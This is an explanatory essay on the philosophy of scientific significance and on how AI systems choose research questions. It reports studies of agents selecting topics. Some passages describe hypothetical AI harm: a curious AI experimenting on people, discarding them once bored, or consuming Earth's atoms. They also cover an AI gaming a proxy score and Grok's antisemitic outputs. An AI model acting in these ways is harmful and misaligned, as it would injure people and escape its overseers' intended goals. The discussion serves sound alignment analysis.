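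This doesn't make truth relative. A subway map that puts a station on the wrong line is wrong whatever passengers use it for. Kitcher similarly accepts that the structure a chemist reports for a molecule doesn't reflect the chemist's social values. But moral, social and practical aims, many of them held by earlier generations, help explain why anyone studies that molecule.

Kitcher also considered goals that might suit any scientist anywhere, such as finding the laws of nature or a single unified account of it. He questioned how valuable these would be, and he doubted that a unified account would explain what people want explained. For example, someone could trace the chemistry behind every birth in a city and still not understand why the numbers of boys and girls stay nearly equal. Natural selection explains this better. When one sex becomes rarer, parents who have more children of that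 sex tend to have more grandchildren, which pushes the ratio back toward equal.

To show how a narrow question comes to matter, Kitcher draws *significance graphs*. The nodes are questions, claims, techniques or pieces of equipment, and an arrow into a node means that it inherits significance from the node before it. Magnus gives an example from medicine before anyone had discovered the bacterium that causes syphilis. Simplified, it looks like this:

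How can people stay healthy? → What causes syphilis? → How do cases vary with climate and season?

Researchers collected the seasonal figures because a pattern might have given them a clue to the cause. Once they had found the bacterium, the figures were still true, but the last reason for asking about them was gone, and researchers asked about the bacterium instead. A question can also become worth asking when circumstances change. If a town's beach were washing away, someone would have a good reason to estimate how much sand was left.

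For Kitcher, some chains begin with practical needs and others with what he calls natural curiosity. Magnus's example of natural curiosity is a child looking up at a fossil *Tyrannosaurus*. She doesn't care whether fossils help geologists find minerals, and Kitcher thinks she doesn't need to, because people simply want to know what dinosaurs were like.

Brown thinks this is a weak place for an explanation to stop. If someone asks why it is valuable to know what dinosaurs were like, Kitcher can only answer that people without such curiosity are unusual. Someone who thinks science should seek the laws of nature could say the same of people who don't care about laws. Scientists also differ in what they are curious about. The Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist Salvador Luria admitted having little enthusiasm for the big problems of the universe. Magnus defends curiosity as a source of significance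 but notes that curiosity can depend on whether a class meets before or after lunch. He therefore doubts that even the idealized public deliberation Kitcher imagines would produce a definite agenda for basic research.

Brown prefers an account based on the philosopher John Dewey, in which inquiry begins when an activity runs into trouble. A doctor who prescribes the usual antibiotic has nothing to investigate until the patient fails to recover. The significance of a problem then depends on how important the activity is and how badly the problem disrupts it. Even a slight doubt about a vaccine's side effects matters a great deal, because vaccination is important. This account explains urgency better than curiosity does. But a man whose sand-counting machine jams also has a problem that disrupts an activity. Brown can call it insignificant only by judging that counting sand is unimportant,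 and that judgement needs a separate basis.

### The structure of the world

Realists think the world makes some descriptions better than others. Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), argues that a fully successful description must be true and must also use the right concepts. A standard example of a wrong concept is "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. With "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, a person could restate every truth about green and blue things. But a green leaf examined today and a blue stone that stays buried until 2101 are both grue, even though they don't share a colour.

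Sider accepts that a description in such terms can be true, but holds that it is still deficient because its divisions don't match those in the world. Finocchiaro (2022), in *Seek the Joints! Avoid the Gruesome! Fidelity as an Epistemic Value*, calls this match "fidelity" and explores it as a second way, besides truth, for a belief to get things right. On this view, Kitcher's comparison with maps is incomplete. Maps can differ in what they show, but a map that divides the world into grue and bleen things draws the boundaries in the wrong place, whatever it is for.

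Grimm uses a similar idea to explain why the sand is dull. When people ask what there is, they want to know what kinds of things exist, not to have an inventory, and "this patch of the Sahara" is not a kind of thing. He suggests that fireflies are interesting because many people assume animals can't glow, so fireflies make them doubt whether their familiar categories are right. A count can become interesting in the same way. The number of redheads in Beiseker, Alberta, is trivial, but if it equalled the number of blondes and brunettes combined, people would want to know why.

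The right concepts exclude questions about grue things, but they don't show which of the remaining questions to ask first. Even if mass, charge and distance are the right terms for physics, a complete description of the world in those terms would include the position of every grain of sand.

Scientists can't learn every fact, so the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in his essay *The Selection of Facts* that they should prefer facts that are likely to recur, because they can use those many times. He imagined a world with eighty million chemical elements, all equally common, instead of the eighty or so that chemists then knew. Nearly every pebble would consist of something new, so studying one would teach nobody anything about the next. In the actual world, a chemist who studies one sample of iron learns about iron everywhere, while someone who counts the grains on a beach learns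 only about that beach on that day. Facts that apply widely also save thought, much as discoveries save bits in Schmidhuber's theory of compression. According to an American Scientist review of Kitcher's book, the physicist Richard Feynman similarly considered a problem important if solving it also shed unexpected light on others.

Reach explains much of what Kitcher leaves to curiosity, and a fact's reach doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. But Magnus notes that leading people to further truths makes a truth significant only if those truths are significant too. A perfect method for counting grains of sand would work on every beach on Earth, but the counts wouldn't matter. Realists can answer that reach should be measured across different kinds of things, so that the law of gravity, which covers tides, planets and falling sand, ranks far above a method that only produces counts. That seems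 right for physics, but it is less convincing for a mother whose child has a rare disease, because she won't judge the importance of a fact about the disease by how many other things it explains.

### Importance from caring

Harry Frankfurt's essay *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) accounts for the mother better. He began with the idea that something is important if it makes an important difference, which is circular because a person would first have to know which differences are important. Frankfurt thought that caring could break the circle. Because the mother cares about her child, the child is important to her, and so is anything that affects the child. Poison in the family's well is important to her even if she has never heard of it, because it threatens her child.

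Caring, as Frankfurt uses the word, is more than wanting or liking. It lasts, guides what a person does, and makes her vulnerable to losses she would otherwise not feel. It therefore resembles interest more than momentary curiosity. Caring also explains why some questions are worth asking even though their answers don't teach us anything general. For example, if a woman wants to know how her grandfather died in a war, hardly anyone would call her question trivial.

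The difficulty is that people can care about anything. Frankfurt discussed someone who cares above all about not stepping on cracks in the pavement. He accepted that avoiding the cracks is important to that person, but said the person is mistaken to care about something that isn't worth caring about. Explaining why it isn't worth caring about requires a standard. Frankfurt looked for one mainly in what caring does for a person's life, and less in any importance the object has on its own.

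Grimm thinks the most interesting question is "How should I live?" and that others are interesting because they bear on it. In his view, people follow the lives of the rich and famous partly because those lives are something like experiments, which show whether money and fame make anyone happy. They want to know how nature works because they can't bring about the life they decide on unless they can predict what their choices will do.

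Grimm raises several problems for his own account. Where his next meal is coming from matters a great deal to his well-being, but it isn't an interesting question. A boy who is fascinated by eclipses doesn't hope to control them. To explain the boy's fascination, Grimm borrows a suggestion from the philosophers James Woodward and Peter Lipton. Interest in explanation may have begun with the need to predict and control, then spread to things no one can control, just as a habit of saving useful objects can turn into stamp collecting. Another possibility is that understanding the world is itself part of a good life. Grimm's answer to why people find it interesting to ask how to live is that "we just do".

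### The Darwinian dilemma

Evolution offers a deeper explanation, and Sharon Street used it to argue against realism about value. Realists about value hold that some things are good, or worth doing, whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Street's 2006 paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Ancestors who were inclined to look after their children, for example, left more descendants than those who weren't.
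2. If there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, then either this influence has nothing to do with those truths or it is connected with them.
3. Suppose it has nothing to do with them. Then natural selection has pushed people's values in directions unrelated to the truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if people had ended up near it. Street compares this to setting sail for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course.
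4. Suppose instead that they are connected, because ancestors who could recognize what was truly valuable survived more often. This is a scientific hypothesis, and there is a simpler one. Valuing your children makes you protect them, and protecting them leaves more descendants, whether or not children have any value independent of people's attitudes.

Careful reflection can't easily remove evolution's influence on people's values, because people test each value against others that evolution has also influenced. Street concluded that value depends on the valuer's attitudes.

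David Enoch and other realists reply that the match between our values and the truth need not be a coincidence. Natural selection favours creatures that value what helps them survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, selection would push their values roughly towards the truth, even if none of them detected it. Critics object that Enoch assumes survival is good, which is the sort of belief in dispute. Realists can answer that nobody can defend the reliability of eyesight without relying on something they have seen, either. Enoch's argument shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but it gives someone who isn't already a realist little reason to become one.

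The dilemma challenges the claim that every inquirer ought to want to describe the world's structure, because that is a claim about value. It doesn't challenge the claim that the world has a structure. Ancestors who mistook a lion for a bush left fewer descendants, and the best explanation of why includes the lion. A realist can therefore have good reason to believe in electrons but much weaker reason to think that an inquirer who ignores them is making a mistake.

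Woodward, whom Grimm quotes, borrows the philosopher Michael Dummett's example of intelligent trees that can observe but never act. Woodward conjectures that they would never have developed the idea of a cause, because they could never change one thing to see what happened to another. On Street's view, if the trees cared only about the pattern of light on their leaves, no fact about value would show that they should care about anything else. On Enoch's view, the trees could be wrong about what matters, and probably would be if the process that formed their values had favoured something that isn't good.

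Grimm thinks such differences affect some judgements more than others. In a world where nearly every animal glowed, people would ignore fireflies and marvel at houseflies, so he suggests that which phenomena are interesting depends on the observer's expectations. He also suggests that basic questions, such as what exists and how to live, may be interesting whoever is asking. The trees count against this second suggestion, since "How does it work?" might never occur to them.

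### A test from mathematics

Mathematics is a good test because people often judge a result important decades before anyone has a use for it, if anyone ever does. It also has trivial truths, such as the fact that the thousandth prime number is 7,919. No one would publish a paper on that. But for more than two thousand years, mathematicians have admired Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

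In *What Is Good Mathematics?* (2007), the mathematician Terence Tao lists about twenty ways mathematics can be good. It can solve a major problem, introduce a powerful technique, reveal an unexpected connection or find an application. It can also be rigorous, beautiful, elegant, deep or well explained. Tao warns that these qualities don't reduce to a single ranking, and that a field can suffer if its members pursue only one.

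Tao's main example is a theorem that Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975. If a set keeps at least a fixed share of the whole numbers, say one in a hundred, however far you count, it must contain evenly spaced sequences of any length, from three numbers, such as 4, 9 and 14, to a million or more. The theorem had no obvious practical use, but mathematicians kept finding new proofs of it with tools from other fields. Hillel Furstenberg used the theory of how moving systems behave over long periods. Timothy Gowers extended Fourier analysis, which breaks complicated patterns into simple waves. In 2004 Ben Green and Tao used the theorem to help prove that the primes contain evenly spaced sequences of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. The primes thin out too quickly for Szemerédi's theorem to cover them by itself, so Green and Tao had to extend it.

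Tao concluded that the best mathematics tends to be part of a larger story, in which one good result leads to others of different kinds. Poincaré and Feynman looked for something similar. Tao's example is some of the best evidence for the realist answer, because mathematicians valued the problem before they knew where it would lead, and it led to several fields that had seemed unrelated. That would be surprising if their taste were only a human quirk. But the evidence is biased, because Tao chose a success, and mathematicians looked for connections mainly among fields they already liked. Nobody has a comparable record of the problems that seemed just as promising and led nowhere.

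Kitcher's graphs describe the same history equally well. One arrow runs from the primes to evenly spaced sequences, and more arrows lead to the techniques for finding them. But the chain starts from a curiosity that most people don't share, and Brown makes a similar complaint about Luria. Frankfurt's account explains why a mathematician might spend ten years on one problem, but not why that problem turned out to be so fruitful.

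Tao's list also mixes qualities that depend on a human audience with others that may not. Good exposition and good teaching matter because people learn slowly and forget. Elegance may matter partly because a person can keep only a few steps of a proof in mind at once. An inquirer with a much larger memory might not mind a ten-thousand-page proof. It would still gain from a technique that solved many problems, because even a very large memory can't hold a separate solution for every case.

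### Three predictions for a non-human inquirer

Realism predicts that all inquirers who want to describe the world well, whether people, trees or machines, will eventually converge on questions about gravity, the chemical elements and the primes, and lose interest in the beach. It doesn't predict this for inquirers with other aims. A realist can say that an AI that wants only titanium cubes ought to want more, but the AI may always ignore this.

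Frankfurt's view predicts that machines and people will ask different questions, because an inquirer's questions depend on what it cares about, and nothing guarantees that a machine will care about the same things as people. As in the treasure example, two inquirers could agree on every law of physics and still want to know entirely different things about the same hospital.

Kitcher's account predicts that the questions people and machines ask would partly overlap, and the graphs suggest where. Suppose people want to stay healthy and a machine wants to keep its parts from rusting. Both chains lead to chemistry, because oxygen takes part in human metabolism and in rust, and to statistics, because doctors and machines both have to tell a real pattern from chance. Only people's chain leads on to syphilis. The machine might also drop the shared subjects earlier, once it knew enough chemistry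 to prevent rust.

Partial overlap is the most plausible of the three predictions. It assumes only that different goals often require the same knowledge, which the value-of-information calculation also implies. It is compatible with either side of the dispute between Street and the realists. The shared questions would probably be mostly about mathematics, basic science and general methods, whereas most of the questions in the Quriosity collection were about other things.

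## Why might an AI's questions drift away from human concerns?

An AI that shared some of people's questions could still spend most of its time on others, even though people build AI systems and usually train them on human writing. There are three reasons to expect this, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

### Endless computations, few of them interesting

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has spent more than four decades running simple programs, many of them cellular automata, to see what they do. The simplest kind of cellular automaton starts with a row of black and white cells, and a rule sets each cell's next colour based on the current colours of that cell and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Adding a third colour raises the number of rules to 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion.

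His argument in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) runs roughly as follows:

1. There is no end to the programs someone could run, or to the theorems, molecules and images someone could list.
2. People care about very few of them.
3. Nothing in the computations themselves marks those few. They become interesting when people study them, name them and build on them.

An AI exploring on its own would nearly always find things that mean nothing to people, and it couldn't predict what they will come to care about. Being original wouldn't make its findings matter more to people. Wolfram told the podcast network TWiT that a sequence of random numbers is original at every step, and that the question is whether it has anything to do with what you care about.

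Wolfram tried several ways of using AI to find the interesting cases. He trained a neural network on typical automaton patterns so that it could flag improbable ones. These were somewhat different from the rest, but they weren't the ones he would have picked. He also looked at untrained networks with random connections, to see what might count as surprising for a network that had learned nothing from people. The functions they computed mostly reflected a mathematical component that designers build into every network, so what counts as surprising depends largely on the network's design.

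Wolfram then looked at what people have already chosen to study. There are 159 possible alkanes (a family of hydrocarbons) with eleven carbon atoms, and at least 42 were missing from the chemical registries he combined. Chemists seem to list those that occur in nature or have useful properties. A network trained on the literature might predict which molecules or theorems people will study next, but Wolfram expects it to look for things similar to those already studied, much as peer reviewers tend to accept what isn't too surprising. He also doubts that any AI could predict future tastes, because he thinks we can't know what we'll like until the time comes. He gives little evidence for this, and people often predict their friends' tastes quite well.

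One of Wolfram's own results counts against the third premise. He listed the theorems of basic logic, starting with the simplest. Most of them follow from earlier ones. The few that don't are almost exactly the ones named in logic textbooks. So a program with no data about logicians could have found the theorems they cared about by looking for those that add new information. Wolfram notes that basic logic is a very constrained case, but the result is what a realist about significance would expect.

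The argument is also about blind search, and nobody builds an AI that picks computations at random. Wolfram accepts this, saying in Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024) that getting a computer to do things we care about necessarily pulls it in human directions. Although his argument shows that a concern with human questions has to come from somewhere, such as training data or instructions, it doesn't show that an AI trained on human writing would lack that concern.

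### How selection favours errors

An AI trained on human records can learn roughly which questions people value, but it will make mistakes. These mistakes become a problem when someone uses it to pick the best question from a very long list. The highest-scoring question probably has real merit, but the AI has probably also overrated it.

Suppose the AI gives each question a score

S = V + E,

where V is the question's true worth to people and E is the AI's error. Let V and E be independent, each following a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a list of 1,000 questions, the truly best one has an expected worth of about 3.2. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because they combine two sources of variation, so the top score is about 1.41 × 3.24, or 4.6. Worth and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half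 of that. The top-scored question therefore has an expected worth of about 2.3.

Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Halving every estimate would correct the one for the chosen option but wouldn't change the choice, because the order would stay the same.

If the errors are normally distributed, the AI is still useful. The question it picks is better on average than a random one, which has an expected worth of 0, and longer lists give better results. This can change if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are not especially rare. Suppose one question in ten has an error above 10, one in a hundred above 100, and in general P(E > x) = 1/x for any x of at least 1, while true worth still varies by only a few points. Among 1,000 questions, the largest error will usually be over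 1,000 and the next largest hundreds of points lower, so the question with the largest error ranks first almost regardless of its worth.

| Questions scored | Worth of the truly best | Worth of the top-scored, normal errors | Worth of the top-scored, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | under 0.001 |

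In the last column, searching harder makes the choice worse, until it is no better than picking at random. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. For example, an AI might learn that papers connecting two distant fields tend to be important, then give a huge score to a meaningless question that mentions forty fields.

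The argument depends on assumptions about how the questions' true worth is distributed, as well as the errors in scoring them. If a few questions are far more valuable than the rest, as the history of science suggests, then true worth is heavy-tailed too. If it followed the same distribution as the errors, the top-scored question would be about as likely to rank first because of its worth as because of a mistake, and pursuing it would be a very good gamble. Nobody has measured either distribution for research questions. People could also read the ten highest-scoring questions and discard the absurd ones, though they would miss mistakes that they share with the AI or can't recognise.

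### The same curiosity in a different learner

Even an AI with exactly the same formula for curiosity as people could ask different questions, because the result depends on what the learner already knows and can learn. For example, the curve fitted to the trivia experiments predicts that a student will be about 0.5 standard deviations more curious than her average when she is half sure of an answer, and about 0.8 standard deviations less curious than her average when she is 99% sure. A language model already knows the answers to most trivia questions, so the same curve would give it very little curiosity about them.

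A learner's curiosity depends on its abilities as well as its knowledge. Suppose someone adds a fourth screen to the three that showed 0s and 1s. This one shows a sequence of "words" picked at random from a fixed set of fifty, each twenty symbols long. A machine that stores everything it sees would steadily get better at predicting the symbols, because it could recognise a word from its first few symbols and guess the rest. A person can't memorise fifty such strings as they go by, so the symbols look random to her. She can still learn the eight-symbol pattern, but the machine masters that almost immediately. If both follow learning progress, she will watch the pattern while the machine watches the words.

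One person's sense of what is interesting can also change over time. In 1981 Wolfram found it interesting when an automaton produced a nested pattern, one that contains smaller copies of itself, but he soon came to see such patterns as routine.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, found evidence that the ideas within a researcher's reach depend on her previous work. They broke thousands of papers about language models into recurring ideas, such as a training method or a way of testing, and used papers published before 2025 to train a program to recognise which ideas go together in one researcher's work. They then tested it on researchers who first appeared in their collection in 2025. For each one, they hid three ideas that the researcher had used in different papers but never combined. The program used the rest of the researcher's work to rank possible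 combinations, and it placed the right one above a wrong one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The study measured what researchers are in a position to think of, which isn't quite the same as what they are curious about.

Machines can also consider questions that are too large for a person to work through. About 4,000 approved drugs can form 8 million pairs and more than 10 billion groups of three. A doctor would never wonder about most of these combinations, but a machine could look for patterns in all of them.

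This argument applies best to an AI guided only by curiosity. A doctor and her patient know very different things about his illness, but both want to know whether the treatment will work. Similarly, an AI that also gave weight to what matters to people might ask different questions than they do, but about the same subjects. If it were guided only by curiosity, it would have no reason to keep studying a disease once it had stopped learning from it, even if patients still needed a cure.

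### Would a curious AI protect people?

Some people see an AI's curiosity as a reason for hope. In July 2023, soon after founding the AI company xAI, Elon Musk proposed building a "maximally curious" AI that would try to understand the universe. He expected it to be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not", and he compared Earth favourably with Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would then have to decide whose morality to use.

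Schmidhuber has made a similar prediction. According to VoiceRank's summary of a podcast interview, he expects superintelligent AI scientists to be fascinated by their own origins and to want to protect life. But in an earlier interview, BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that they would be mostly interested in one another, just as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs. He added that being smarter than ants doesn't lead people to kill them. On this view, the AIs' lack of interest in humans is what protects us, which isn't very reassuring, since people with nothing against ants still destroy their nests when they build.

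The blogger Scott Alexander responded to Musk's alignment plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the idea of a curious AI but argued that the plan wouldn't work and would be bad if it did.

His first objection, in short, is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group while the other half flourishes. It might also lose interest. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they knew. Leaving human society intact may also be an inefficient way to study it. An AI could instead scan everyone, run simulations and use the Earth's atoms for something else.

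The point about losing interest is the strongest, because an agent that follows learning progress or compression progress would lose interest in people once it had no more to learn about them. Musk could reply that there is always more to learn because people keep inventing new things, and that an AI unsure of what it might want to know later should avoid destroying something it can't replace. That would give the AI a reason to keep some people alive, but not to let them live well, since being interested in something doesn't prevent harming it.

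Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Developers can reward an AI for acting curious, but many different goals would earn the same rewards. An AI that explores jungles and sends probes to distant moons might have the goal of knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, leaving nothing to be uncertain about. Another AI might value complexity and end up preferring random noise to people. An AI that followed compression progress would avoid this mistake, because it can't learn anything from noise, but it might still replace people with something else, such as an endless supply of easy puzzles that it generated itself. Alexander would prefer an AI that follows orders, partly because its owner could tell it to be curious and still tell it to stop.

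In 2025, Musk was still trying to make xAI's model, Grok, "truth-seeking". *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, discusses the results. After xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated" and suggested training new versions on cleaner data. The episode supports the view that developers can't reliably give an AI the goal they intend, but it is weak evidence about what a curious AI would do, because the instruction concerned political claims. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI that valued truth above everything else would be deadly, because happy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

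### Aliens on purpose

An AI that departs from human interests might also find good questions that people have missed. The information scientist Don Swanson showed how this can happen without AI. Some researchers had linked Raynaud's disorder, which cuts off the blood supply to the fingers, to thick blood, and others knew that fish oil thins blood. Swanson combined these findings and suggested that fish oil might relieve the disorder, an idea that nobody in either field was well placed to have. Experiments later supported several of his suggestions.

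Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built a network that connects research papers with their authors and with the materials and properties they mention. A program then takes random walks through the network. A walk might go from a disease to a paper about it, then to one of the paper's authors, and then to a drug in another of that author's papers. The drugs that these walks reach most often are the ones researchers are most likely to think of.

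They tested the method on COVID-19, using research published before 2020. Within a year, between 36% and 38% of the treatments it suggested had entered clinical trials, compared with 10% of those suggested by a program that used only the text of papers. Entering a trial doesn't mean that a drug works, but the test shows that the choice of what to study depends on who has worked with whom as well as on the evidence.

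A program that can predict which ideas scientists will think of can also avoid them. In *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, Sourati and Evans (2022) gave their program a setting, β, that runs from −1 to 1. At 0, the program considers only how plausible a suggestion is, judging by the text of earlier papers. Negative values favour suggestions that scientists are likely to think of, and positive values favour those they are likely to miss. At −1 and 1, the program ignores plausibility.

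As β rose, scientists generally took longer to discover the suggestions, if they did so at all. None of the COVID-19 suggestions with a positive β turned up in later research during the period studied. To judge the suggestions' quality, Sourati and Evans used theoretical models, which estimate, for example, how well a material would turn heat into electricity. The average quality held up until β reached about 0.4, then collapsed. For some properties, the overlooked suggestions scored better than published discoveries. The best values of β were usually between 0.2 and 0.3. These scores are estimates rather than laboratory results, and they were available for only about 45% of the properties.

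Artiles and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on language models. Their program scores combinations of three ideas for coherence (how well the ideas fit together in a single paper) and for how unlikely existing researchers are to think of them. A weight, again called β, sets the balance between the two scores, from 0 (only coherence) to 1 (only unlikelihood). Using papers published before 2025, they ranked 1.14 million combinations and checked how many of the 2,424 that appeared in papers the following year were in the top 10,000. A random list of 10,000 would include about 21 of them, including 12 that no earlier paper had used.

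| β | Combinations found | Of these, entirely new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate preference for unlikely ideas helped the program find more new combinations, but with the preference set to 0.6, it was already doing little better than chance. The test counts only ideas that somebody published within a year, which puts unusual ideas at a disadvantage.

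The same study suggests that current language models have the opposite problem. Artiles and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a novel idea 300 times and got the equivalent of about 57 different ideas, compared with 225 from their own program. Human experts gave the two sets the same average quality rating, but rated only ten ideas from each. When an automated system developed ten of Claude's ideas into research reports, the number about how networks work on the inside, a popular topic, rose from two to eight. Wolfram predicted this "more of the same." Two of the researchers co-founded a company that makes research-discovery tools, so independent tests would be useful.

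### Irrelevant and unfamiliar questions

Someone who sees a strange question for the first time may not be able to tell whether it is irrelevant or only unfamiliar. Once she understands an unfamiliar question, she can follow the steps from it to something she cares about, as from fish oil to thinner blood to warmer fingers. If the question is irrelevant, even a full explanation doesn't lead to anything she cares about, as would probably be the case with counts of the sand grains on ten thousand beaches.

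By this test, most of the successes so far are new answers to questions people were already asking. Sourati and Evans chose what to look for, such as a treatment for asthma, and their program only suggested candidates. Artiles and colleagues built their combinations entirely from ideas in published papers. Both programs also needed a measure of plausibility or coherence learned from human research, and their results became useless when that measure was given too little weight. Neither study tested whether an AI could also choose good targets for itself.

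People also leave some questions alone on purpose. Artiles and colleagues warn that their program can't tell ideas nobody has thought of from ideas researchers avoid because they are dangerous or unethical, so they advise against using it in fields with possible military or criminal applications without a separate safety analysis.

Even when an AI's questions are harmless, it takes time to sort the useful ones from the useless. In 2000 Wolfram used a computer to find the simplest axiom from which all of basic logic follows, along with a proof that it works. In a 2026 question-and-answer session, he said he had recently gone back to the proof with the latest AI and still found it incomprehensible. The result answers a question he had asked, but he has learned nothing about mathematics from the proof. He also described a batch of mostly AI-written research from his own institute. Some of it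 was useless, and it took a lot of effort to read through it and find out which parts.

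## What do AI systems study when the choice is theirs?

The programs that suggested overlooked drugs and materials worked on targets people had chosen. Researchers have since given language-model agents more choice, but the extent of that choice is easy to exaggerate. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates three decisions: which area to work in, which question to ask within it, and which results to show other people. An AI system may make one of these decisions but not the others.

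In earlier demonstrations, people mostly chose the subject at the start and selected the results at the end. The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, worked in a subfield that its user specified. With a second version, the developers submitted the three papers they found most promising to a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. This is evidence that the system can do publishable research, but poor evidence about what it would study if left alone, because the developers had ruled out most subjects beforehand and held back the papers they found less promising.

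Fujimura, of Otsuma Women's University in Japan, let a language-model agent choose what to research and reported every run. A human set the area in a sentence or two. The agent then listed candidate questions, chose one, did the research on a laptop and wrote a paper.

### How the instructions changed the topic

Fujimura developed the system over 13 trial runs, revising the instructions after each one. The first run had no set area and gave the agent the least restricted choice in the study. The agent thought of only two questions, both mathematical, and chose a variant of the birthday problem, a classic probability exercise about how likely it is that two people in a group share a birthday. It had three hours but finished in about 12 minutes.

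The instructions for the next nine runs set computer science as the area. Smaller changes to the instructions, such as a different intended audience, coincided with large changes in what the agents proposed. The table shows how many candidate questions in runs 4 to 11 were on each subject.

| Area and readers in the instructions | Model | AI, its tools or research practice | Computer systems or mathematics | Society |
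|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science; "AI-era problems" welcome | Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| The same | GPT-6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Computer science; readers are AI research agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| The same | Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| The same | GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Computer science; readers work in the field | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| The same | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 12 | 0 |
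| Any field; societal problems and open data suggested | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 1 | 14 |

When the instructions named future AI research agents as the readers, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote mostly about how AI models behave and how research is done. One study it chose tested whether language-model agents check their work less after a result that supports their hypothesis. The intended readers may explain this focus better than self-preoccupation does, since a person asked to write for nurses would probably write about nursing. But Opus had also leaned towards AI before the readers changed, and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed few questions about these topics for the same readers. The model and the instructions both seem to have mattered, but these runs can't show how much each contributed.

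In the tenth run, 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching (keeping copies of data for quick reuse) or removing duplicate data. The instructions had put similar limits on the agent's own work, and Fujimura suspects the agent took its topics from its working conditions. If so, it resembles the imagined machine that studied chemistry to keep its parts from rusting. But these are ordinary subjects in computer science, the field the agent had to work in, and it had no evident stake in the answers.

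The largest change came in the eleventh run. Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting societal problems that the agent could study with open data. The agent was also told not to draw topics from its resource limits, and was given a new description of its readers. Fourteen of the 15 new candidates were about society, and none matched a candidate from the previous two runs with the same model. The agent went from studying caches to studying how water companies and regulators monitor PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in drinking water. Fujimura describes this as a move to a different area rather than an increase in freedom, because no run removed the restriction without adding a suggestion.

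The models also differed when they wrote about the same area. In the last two trial runs, both wrote almost entirely about societal problems. The instructions were in Japanese, and 14 of Claude Opus 5.5's 15 candidates used Japanese institutions and data, but none of GPT-6.1 Sol's did.

These observations come from building a system, and Fujimura doesn't present them as controlled comparisons. The model, its working environment and other parts of the instructions changed along with the sentences about the area, and the counts rely on Fujimura's own classification. Most versions of the instructions had only one run. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the shift from caches to drinking water, because when the area stayed almost the same between the ninth and tenth runs, the agent repeated about seven of its earlier ideas without having seen them. A proper test would run the same model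 many times with each version of a single sentence.

### Five runs with nothing left out

Fujimura then fixed the instructions and ran the system five times with GPT-6.1 Sol. The area was now a new technology applied to a societal problem. The agent had to find its question by a set procedure:

1. Write down the first three ideas that come to mind and mark them as obvious.
2. List at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, and look for people outside computer science who could now make a judgement that they couldn't make before.
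3. Check which public data exist, and write at least twelve more questions.
4. Revise or discard questions that don't need the new technology, that someone has already answered, whose answers follow from definitions, or whose answers no public record could confirm. Discard those that need a technology the agent can't use, or whose answers wouldn't change anyone's decision.
5. Score the questions, send the best five to another AI model for criticism, and choose one.

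This took the agent between 33 and 72 minutes. Over the five runs it wrote 77 candidates, all about society or the environment and none about AI itself. Seventeen concerned the environment, 14 disasters and water, and 12 food and farming. Health, transport and welfare, and materials had seven each, and the rest were about public administration, energy and cultural heritage.

The chosen questions were practical and rather narrow.

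| What the agent asked | What it found |
|---|---|
| Do certain corrections help satellite data reveal yearly gains and losses of tree cover in the United States? | Not consistently |
| How much do separate forecasts for several places reveal about the chance that many of them will be hot at once? | Not much, unless forecasters also publish certain combined figures |
| Does revisiting the same places help to measure changes in the diversity of Swiss crops? | Yes, compared with visiting new places, but assuming no change was more accurate still |
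| Does a new kind of satellite data help mapmakers find small wetlands? | Yes in the planned test, but not reliably in other mapping projects |
| Does the same kind of data help to match wetlands with similar water conditions? | The study couldn't establish that it does |

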